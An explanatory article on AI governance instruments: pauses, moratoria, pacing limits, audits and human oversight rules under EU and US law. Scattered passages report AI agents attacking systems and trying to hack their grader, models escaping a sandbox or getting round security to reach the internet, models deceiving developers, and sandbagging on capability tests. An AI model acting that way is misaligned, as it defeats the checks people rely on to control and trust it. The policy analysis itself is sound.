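# Pauses, moratoria and mandated human oversight of AI: why governments adopt them and what they do

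## What pauses, moratoria and human oversight mandates are

Pauses, moratoria and human oversight mandates are legal instruments governments use to restrict artificial intelligence (AI). A pause stops some AI activity for a time, while a human oversight mandate allows the activity but requires a person to take part in it. Suppose a city government worries that the software local employers use to screen job applicants is discriminatory. It could forbid employers to use the software, require a person to approve every rejection, or allow the software on condition that an outside examiner tests it and the employer publishes the results.

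New York City took the last course with its Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a screening tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The tool's seller does not have to get it audited. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act if the audit shows a wide gap between groups, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

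The three options differ greatly in what the city must check to enforce them. Under a ban, it has to find out whether an employer runs the software. Under the approval rule, it has to find out whether a person really looked at each rejection, which leaves much less evidence than running the software does. Under the audit rule, it can start by checking a web page, but it then has to judge whether the information there is true.

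### Stops on building, releasing and using AI

A pause is a temporary legal stop to developing, releasing or using an AI system. A moratorium is a pause that a law or official order imposes, with a fixed term or a stated condition for ending it. Pacing is milder and limits how fast frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) improves, without necessarily stopping it.

The choice of which activity to stop matters a great deal. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a series of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, and damage follows. A government can stop this process at any of the early steps.

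A halt to building new AI systems does not stop the use of existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for instance, discusses an international agreement under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to halt frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. To enforce such a halt, an authority needs to know where specialised AI chips are and what they are used for. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate limits on training a model, on refining it afterwards and on running it, because each requires different monitoring. They judge that governments could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology, while chips that securely report their own location still lack working prototypes. Developers can also make progress through better algorithms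 and data, so tracking chips is not enough. Barnett and colleagues therefore also consider a halt to making new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because advanced chip factories are few, large and expensive.

A stop on release keeps a model from the public or withdraws one already released. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Export controls can have a similar effect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government used them in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on July 1, after training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order.

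A stop on use binds the people and organisations that apply AI. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, and several cities have barred their police from using facial recognition. These rules can target one harm in one setting, but the authority then has to monitor many users instead of a few developers. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that rules closer to the chips are easier to enforce but less able to distinguish between uses. A limit on chips, for example, holds back medical research along with weapons development. Such a restriction is blunt, meaning that it limits an activity as a whole, whatever the risk of the particular system or use. Use bans can also be blunt. A city's ban on all hiring software, for instance, would cover fair tools as well as unfair ones.

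Perez adds another target for a pause, systems that are already running, and finds that the law mostly neglects them. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding stop of any kind and only three provide a way to halt a system in operation. None fully specifies when operation may resume.

Governments have set older moratoria to end either on a fixed date or when a condition is met. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling for a fixed term of six months, though, as Perez recounts, a court blocked that order and the government replaced it with a second one. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they set no end date, and each aircraft could fly again once its operator had made the required corrections. Proposals for AI pauses face the same choice. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project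 that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses, uses fixed dates. The United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips in between. A date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A condition follows the problem more closely, but somebody has to judge whether developers have met it.

In American politics, "moratorium" can also refer to the opposite policy. In 2025, members of Congress tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped states from regulating AI and left developers free to continue.

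### A person who decides, approves or intervenes

A human oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person make a decision themselves, approve an AI system's decision, or be able to override it. In hiring, a recruiter who makes the decision reads the application, perhaps alongside the software's score, and decides the outcome. A recruiter who approves decisions signs rejections that the software has drafted. A recruiter who can only override decisions watches the software send rejections and can stop or reverse them.

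Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by whether the process can produce a result when the person is absent. They call a legally required decision or approval a "gate", because the process yields nothing without it. If the law requires only that a person have the power to intervene, they call that power a "switch". If the recruiter stays home for a day, no rejections go out under a gate, but they all go out under a switch. A mandatory signature is a gate even if it has become routine. A system that gives a person thirty seconds to object before it acts has only a switch, though it may look much the same on the screen.

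Whether a person must decide or only approve, the system cannot act until they do, but the two roles differ in where the judgement comes from. A judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the evidence and the law could have reached a view without the score. Someone who signs a finished recommendation may never form their own view, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The difference is hard to enforce because the two signatures look identical from outside.

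Oversight also varies by when a person can intervene. Someone monitoring a system live can stop a decision, while someone who reads the logs afterward can only improve later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Sometimes only the last is possible. A driver cannot veto an automatic emergency brake in time, for example, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand.

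European law provides for human oversight in two ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally means that a person must take part. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The provider must build in that control, and the organisation using the system assigns the person who operates it. Baum and Laux argue that the power to interrupt a system may protect people better than a requirement that a person take part, because an official who approves everything could satisfy the wording of Article 22. Their argument depends on the overseer having the preparation, information and authority to act, which Article 14 requires but cannot guarantee.

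Some rules both ban automated decisions and require human ones. Texas forbids firms that review medical claims for insurers from letting an automated system make, "wholly or partly", a decision to refuse treatment, so a person must make any such decision.

### Audits, incident reports and provenance labels

Information-producing rules create a duty to generate evidence about AI systems. In an audit, someone other than the team responsible examines a system or company against stated criteria. New York's hiring rule also bars anyone who helped develop the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, from auditing it.

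Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified harms or near misses within a set time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose it on large frontier developers. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Perez points out that neither law lets anyone interrupt the model after such a report.

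A provenance requirement is a duty to mark content so that others can tell whether and how AI made it. California's AI Transparency Act places this duty on companies that provide generative AI. If a licensee alters the system so that it can no longer carry the label, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system. New York's hiring rule similarly forbids the use of unaudited tools. Rules for gathering information about AI can therefore also restrict its use.

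| Instrument | What it forbids or requires | Who bears the duty | What the authority must observe | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium on building | No new training or research above a limit | Developers, sometimes chip makers | Chips, computing use, research | Date or condition |
| Pause or moratorium on release | No offering of a model, or its withdrawal | Developers and providers | Who has access | Date or condition |
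| Pause or moratorium on use | No AI for a given task | Employers, insurers, public agencies | Conduct of many users | Date or condition |
| Pacing | Slower gains in capability | Frontier developers | Capabilities and computing over time | When the limit expires or changes |
| Human oversight mandate | A person decides, approves or can override | Organisations using AI; providers build the controls | Whether the person exercises judgement | Usually only by repeal |
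| Audit | An examination against stated criteria | Users or developers | The findings and the auditor's independence | Often repeats, as in New York's yearly audit |
| Incident reporting | Notice of specified harms or near misses | Developers or users | Incidents that nobody reported | Usually only by repeal |
| Provenance requirement | Marks on AI-made content | Providers of generative AI, sometimes platforms | Whether labels are present and survive | Usually only by repeal |

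### Counting gains and losses

The welfare effect of a rule is the change in everyone's benefits minus harms and costs, compared with what would have happened without the rule. As a sum:

*welfare effect = harm averted − benefits lost or delayed − costs of compliance and enforcement + value of information gained*

A rule's effect depends mostly on what would have happened without it. Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year in a city, and the city bans it. Employers go back to human screeners, who have biases of their own and wrongly reject 250, so the ban prevents only 50 wrongful rejections a year. If the human screeners wrongly rejected 350, the ban would add 50. Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places, firms or tools the restriction does not reach, can further reduce any gain.

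The benefits lost by restricting AI are easy to overlook. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing virology from a model's knowledge, which might hinder a bioterrorist but also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Stopping a running system can also cause damage when other services depend on it. If the stop is temporary, some of the benefits are only delayed, and the delay may have option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

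An assessment of an audit, ban or pause should count its effect on what people learn, because information improves later decisions. An audit produces some information directly. A ban on use prevents people from learning by using the system, although a pause may give researchers time to study it in other ways.

A total can also obscure who bears the costs. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the costs of preventive rules fall first on developers, who typically pass them on to customers. When the law instead provides compensation after harm occurs, the costs fall first on victims, many of whom cannot afford a lawyer. Large companies absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a rule may strengthen the large firms it regulates. No formula settles how to weigh these groups against each other. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*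 that every method of comparing policies involves value choices about what to measure and how much weight to give it, and that analysts should at least make those choices explicit.

### The two errors

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something beneficial. The statistical terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" don't reliably distinguish the two, because writers apply them in opposite ways. *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting) calls approving a bad product a Type I error, while *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) calls approving an unsafe drug a Type II error.

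Both works concern the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, and most of the thinking about these errors comes from there. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a life that a drug saves a weight of 1 and a life that it takes a weight of *w*. A regulator who follows this rule approves a drug when

*lives saved > w × lives lost*

When *w* = 1, the regulator keeps as many people alive as possible. If a drug would save 200 people and kill 100, the regulator approves it at *w* = 1 but blocks it at *w* = 3. Blocking it leads to 100 more deaths than approving it would.

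Blocking is the harder error to see because its victims rarely know who they are. A death caused by an approved drug involves a known product and an official who approved it, but the family of a patient who dies for lack of a drug still under review may never have heard of that drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, adds that harmful approvals tend to be corrected because they lead to complaints and lawsuits, which mistaken refusals do not. It repeats a former FDA official's story about a supervisor who agreed that the evidence for a new insulin was compelling but would not sign after only four months' review, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The story is one man's recollection, and the page is advocacy. Still, comparing countries can reveal blocking errors. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the United States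 approved the cancer drug Eloxatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so.

The asymmetry only partly carries over to AI. Banning or withdrawing a chatbot has visible losers, because people notice when they lose a tool they use every day. Stopping development has almost none, because people don't miss a system that never existed. The harm from a mistaken approval can also be hard to see, since an applicant rejected by biased software usually gets the same email as any other rejected applicant. Complaints and lawsuits can later drive a bad hiring tool off the market, but for irreversible harm such corrections come too late.

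## The case for slowing or stopping AI by law

People who want the law to slow or stop frontier AI worry mainly about harm that nobody could repair afterwards. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some harms from advanced AI, above all a permanent loss of human control over it, cannot be undone.
2. AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards against misuse and loss of control.
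3. No company or country can safely slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.
4. So the law has to slow all of them together.

The first premise rules out the usual way of regulating a new product, which is to let people use it and tighten the rules after accidents. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, points out that judging a risk after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible.

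Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two grounds for the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is one person's forecast, and the speed-up is easier to document. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its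 staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The third premise depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei estimates that American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, so a lab that stopped for a year could lose its whole lead. But the premise is too strong for short delays. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some training in 2026 without any law, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading proves little, and a six-week delay is far shorter than most advocates want, so the premise may still hold for the longer delays they want.

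Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the law also applies to the rivals, including foreign ones, and developers use the time well.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During that time the labs were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs did not agree to a pause, and no government imposed one.

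Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His objection is fair for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of the letter, since writing protocols and training auditors did not require more capable models, and he now asks for much the same things.

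By July 2026 the demand had changed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time". On that reasoning, the tools are worth having even if nobody ever needs to use them. Some signatories wanted more than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment describing "a deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow down.

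Some outsiders doubted that the AI companies were sincere about slowing down. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it did not look like a genuine call to slow down.

Amodei's September essay goes beyond building the ability to slow AI development and proposes three steps toward slowing it. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step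 and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said explicitly that pacing progress would not halt training.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that rival leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. It is less clear what they endorsed. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and added that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. A company can accept all of that without agreeing to any particular pace of development.

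The agreement that followed was also loose. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's contents as "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates none. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". Anyone who accepts the third premise would expect a voluntary pact to fail just when slowing down becomes expensive.

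### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

On November 30 both companies published something more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds. The thresholds would bar a developer from training or deploying a model above a certain capability level until its safeguards had improved to match.

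The speed limit is the newest idea. AI companies have used AI to write code and tune their chips for years, and Amodei does not object to that. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its own successor, which then builds the next, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Since there is no obvious line between the two, the law would impose a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

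Anthropic has committed to less than the law Amodei proposes would require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. It has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh, it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Parekh says Amodei calls these steps experiments, so they do not bind the company permanently.

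In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates and compares the effects the measures would have on two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
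| 60–90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining, which made the headlines, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Even so, the 14-day wait probably matters more, because it applies again with each new frontier AI model.

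Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's new commitments hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading the commitments, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles for shared standards but give no such numbers. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gets compared with people. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is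 Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow.

In the firmest sentence of OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman had told the UN Security Council in early November that developers should defer training unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). OpenAI has not said who would judge that case. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the two principles a fancy way of saying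 there are no limits.

OpenAI has stopped training when something went wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. By contrast, Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

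### Four ways to write the limit

A law needs a limit that somebody can check. A week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project proposed four such limits for the United States. The plan would start with the simplest and move towards those that work better but are harder to administer, using either the second or the third but not both.

The first option is a temporary full stop. Companies could use their computing power only to serve outside customers with existing models, and would have to leave the rest idle. Customers would keep their chatbots and companies would keep their revenue, but nobody could train a frontier model. The group considers this option quick to introduce because inspectors would only have to check that no chips were being used for anything else. The stop would be incomplete, because companies could still generate training data to use later, and their staff could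 keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could then use no more than 5,000 to make its models more capable. The group assumes that the safety work would also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5,000 chips would.

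Inspectors would need extensive access inside the company to enforce the customer share, because they would have to confirm that the customers are real outsiders and that the company is not training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from elsewhere. For the safety share, they would mostly check whether the company has published its results and code. The group chose publication because safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. A company that used its safety chips to improve its products would pay for all of the work and then have to share the results with its competitors. But a company might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, allowing approved exceptions to publication, and raising the share if the arrangement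 works.

Regulators would measure how capable a company's models are, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares accordingly. A company could try to avoid tighter limits by training its models to underperform on the tests. The group thinks inspectors could usually detect this, for instance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

The third option would allow only older models to help with AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. It is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Inspectors would have to establish when each model finished training and whether the company is using newer models for AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing and safety work, but companies could exploit any exemption. The less AI contributes to AI research, the less effect the rule would have, so people who doubt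 that recursive self-improvement is coming have less reason to oppose it. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The fourth option caps the risk itself. Several independent assessors, again with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a threshold, such as 1% a month. The assessors would have to examine much more than computing power, including how the company monitors its models, whether it has a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and whether its managers would follow that plan. A company could then move fast when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods.

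A threshold of 1% a month is not a cautious one. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

*1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%*

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the 1% risk threshold it proposed is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose 1% because its illustrative figures put the risk of AI takeover at 75% with no slowdown, and at around 40% under a cap that still kept the United States ahead of China. Nobody has a tested way of estimating such probabilities. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on chips that applied equally to every company would be harder to use that way. In July the group considered a risk threshold the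 ideal system if done well. By December, Lifland argued that it was the wrong method for now and preferred caps on the computing power used for AI research.

### Who wants a ban, a pause or only a brake

Advocates of slowing AI by law agree on much of the argument but want quite different laws. The most far-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in November by the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that a list of precursors broad enough to stop superintelligence early may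 also cover products that people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

Lifland wants to pause AI development until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, rather than ban superintelligence outright. Under his proposal, the United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deal could follow the five-year pause in the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland believes a domestic slowdown alone cannot be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused any deal, the United States would resume development, going as slowly as it could without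 losing. The group still sees value in slowing down domestically first, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to copy or steal.

Amodei opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. The real disagreement is over whether safe development is possible. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. A few months at each step may be enough if Amodei is right, but would do little to solve the problem if Lifland is.

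The signatories of the July statement did not have to settle that question, because they asked only for the ability to slow down. Some people would build that ability but not use it until the last moment, which is a reasonable position. The AI Futures Project itself holds that time is worth most late in the process, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. But nobody knows when the last moment is, as Häggström's image of fog illustrates. A government that has never inspected a data centre would also have to learn how during the emergency.

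In the essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputed a related assumption, that slowing AI is too unrealistic to attempt. Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power, without considering it extraordinary. Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because a country that won a race to build an AI nobody can control would lose along with everyone else instead of gaining a weapon. A country that believes the danger is real therefore has a selfish reason to hold back. If Grace is right, governments need not wait for an emergency and could begin with modest limits, then tighten them as they learn. The argument is less persuasive to a rival that thinks the danger is small, since that rival still expects to benefit from winning.

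## The case for requiring a human decision-maker

Limits on training frontier models would do little about the software that already helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or an operation. Many people with no opinion about superintelligence want a person to make those decisions, for different reasons. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles a person might play in an automated process. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they intend, since each requires different skills and support. Most human oversight mandates rest on one or more of four reasons, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

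### Errors, answerability, a hearing and jobs

A person may catch errors that software misses. A benefits officer might know, for instance, that a claimant's sudden jump in income is a payroll mistake, while the software calculates correctly from the wrong figure. EU lawmakers rely on this reason in the AI Act. Under *Article 14*, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This reason would be much weaker if experiments showed that reviewers miss most such errors.

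Somebody should also be answerable for the decision. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues this for government. Soldiers and civil servants restrain an American president partly because they have their own duty to obey the law and fewer legal protections than the president if they break it. The threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to obey, and a single system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The essay proposes that Congress approve particular government uses of AI in advance, not that a person make every decision. Its argument supports keeping people who can refuse an order, which is very different from having a clerk sign a thousand forms a day. The argument is weaker for private companies, because a court can make a bank pay damages without identifying an individual who made the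 decision.

Others believe that an institution owes people a decision by someone who can hear them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, and that written submissions alone were not enough. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson go further in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that whoever passes judgement should be someone who could one day be in the position of the person being judged, which rules out a machine however accurate it is. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people are owed a human decision and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve them better. This dispute is about what makes a procedure fair, so accuracy tests cannot settle it. Many mandates, however, give the affected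 person no way to reach the decision-maker, and the argument that people are owed a hearing does not support those mandates.

The last reason to require a human is that it protects jobs and slows change. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, have backed bills to keep a person in autonomous trucks partly for this reason. Slowness can also be useful in itself. If a faulty system can issue a million decisions before anyone complains, a reviewer who limits it to a few hundred a day reduces the damage even without changing any of them. But everyone waits longer and pays more, including people whose applications are straightforward.

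### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

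The scope of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". European data protection authorities warned in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid the article by adding token human review. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Neither the article nor the guidelines specify a minimum time per case or required training.

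Companies whose staff merely rubber-stamp automated decisions risk having courts treat those decisions as solely automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that the staff's part amounted to little more than a symbolic act and treated the decisions as solely automated.

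Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency that had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer is involved but nearly always follows the score.

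Article 22 gives people only a limited right to a hearing. It lets them give their point of view and contest the result, but it no longer applies once a person is genuinely involved in the decision. A recruiter who reads an application carefully and rejects it without speaking to the applicant has complied with the rule.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automated decisions, now prohibited with limited exceptions, would become permitted with conditions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could also count automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. A lender could then use the contract exception even if it employed a thousand loan officers. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop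 the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. The existing Article 22 remains the law until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

### What Article 14 will ask of an overseer

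The AI Act is more specific about what the human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The most exact requirement applies to systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

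The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Neither article sets a number of training hours, a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. EU lawmakers also softened a related duty in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

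This leaves plenty of room for token compliance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies asked to show human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows that somebody has the job title, but not whether that person has ever overruled the software or what happened to them if they did.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective, because the answer depends partly on what the overseer understands. *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a similar problem with the duty to make overseers aware of their own bias, and adds that the Act concentrates on providers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of that bias. A reviewer with ninety seconds per file can understand automation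 bias and still approve cases without checking them properly. Organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so an inspector could look for hundreds of approvals an hour with no reversals, provided the logs record what the reviewer did.

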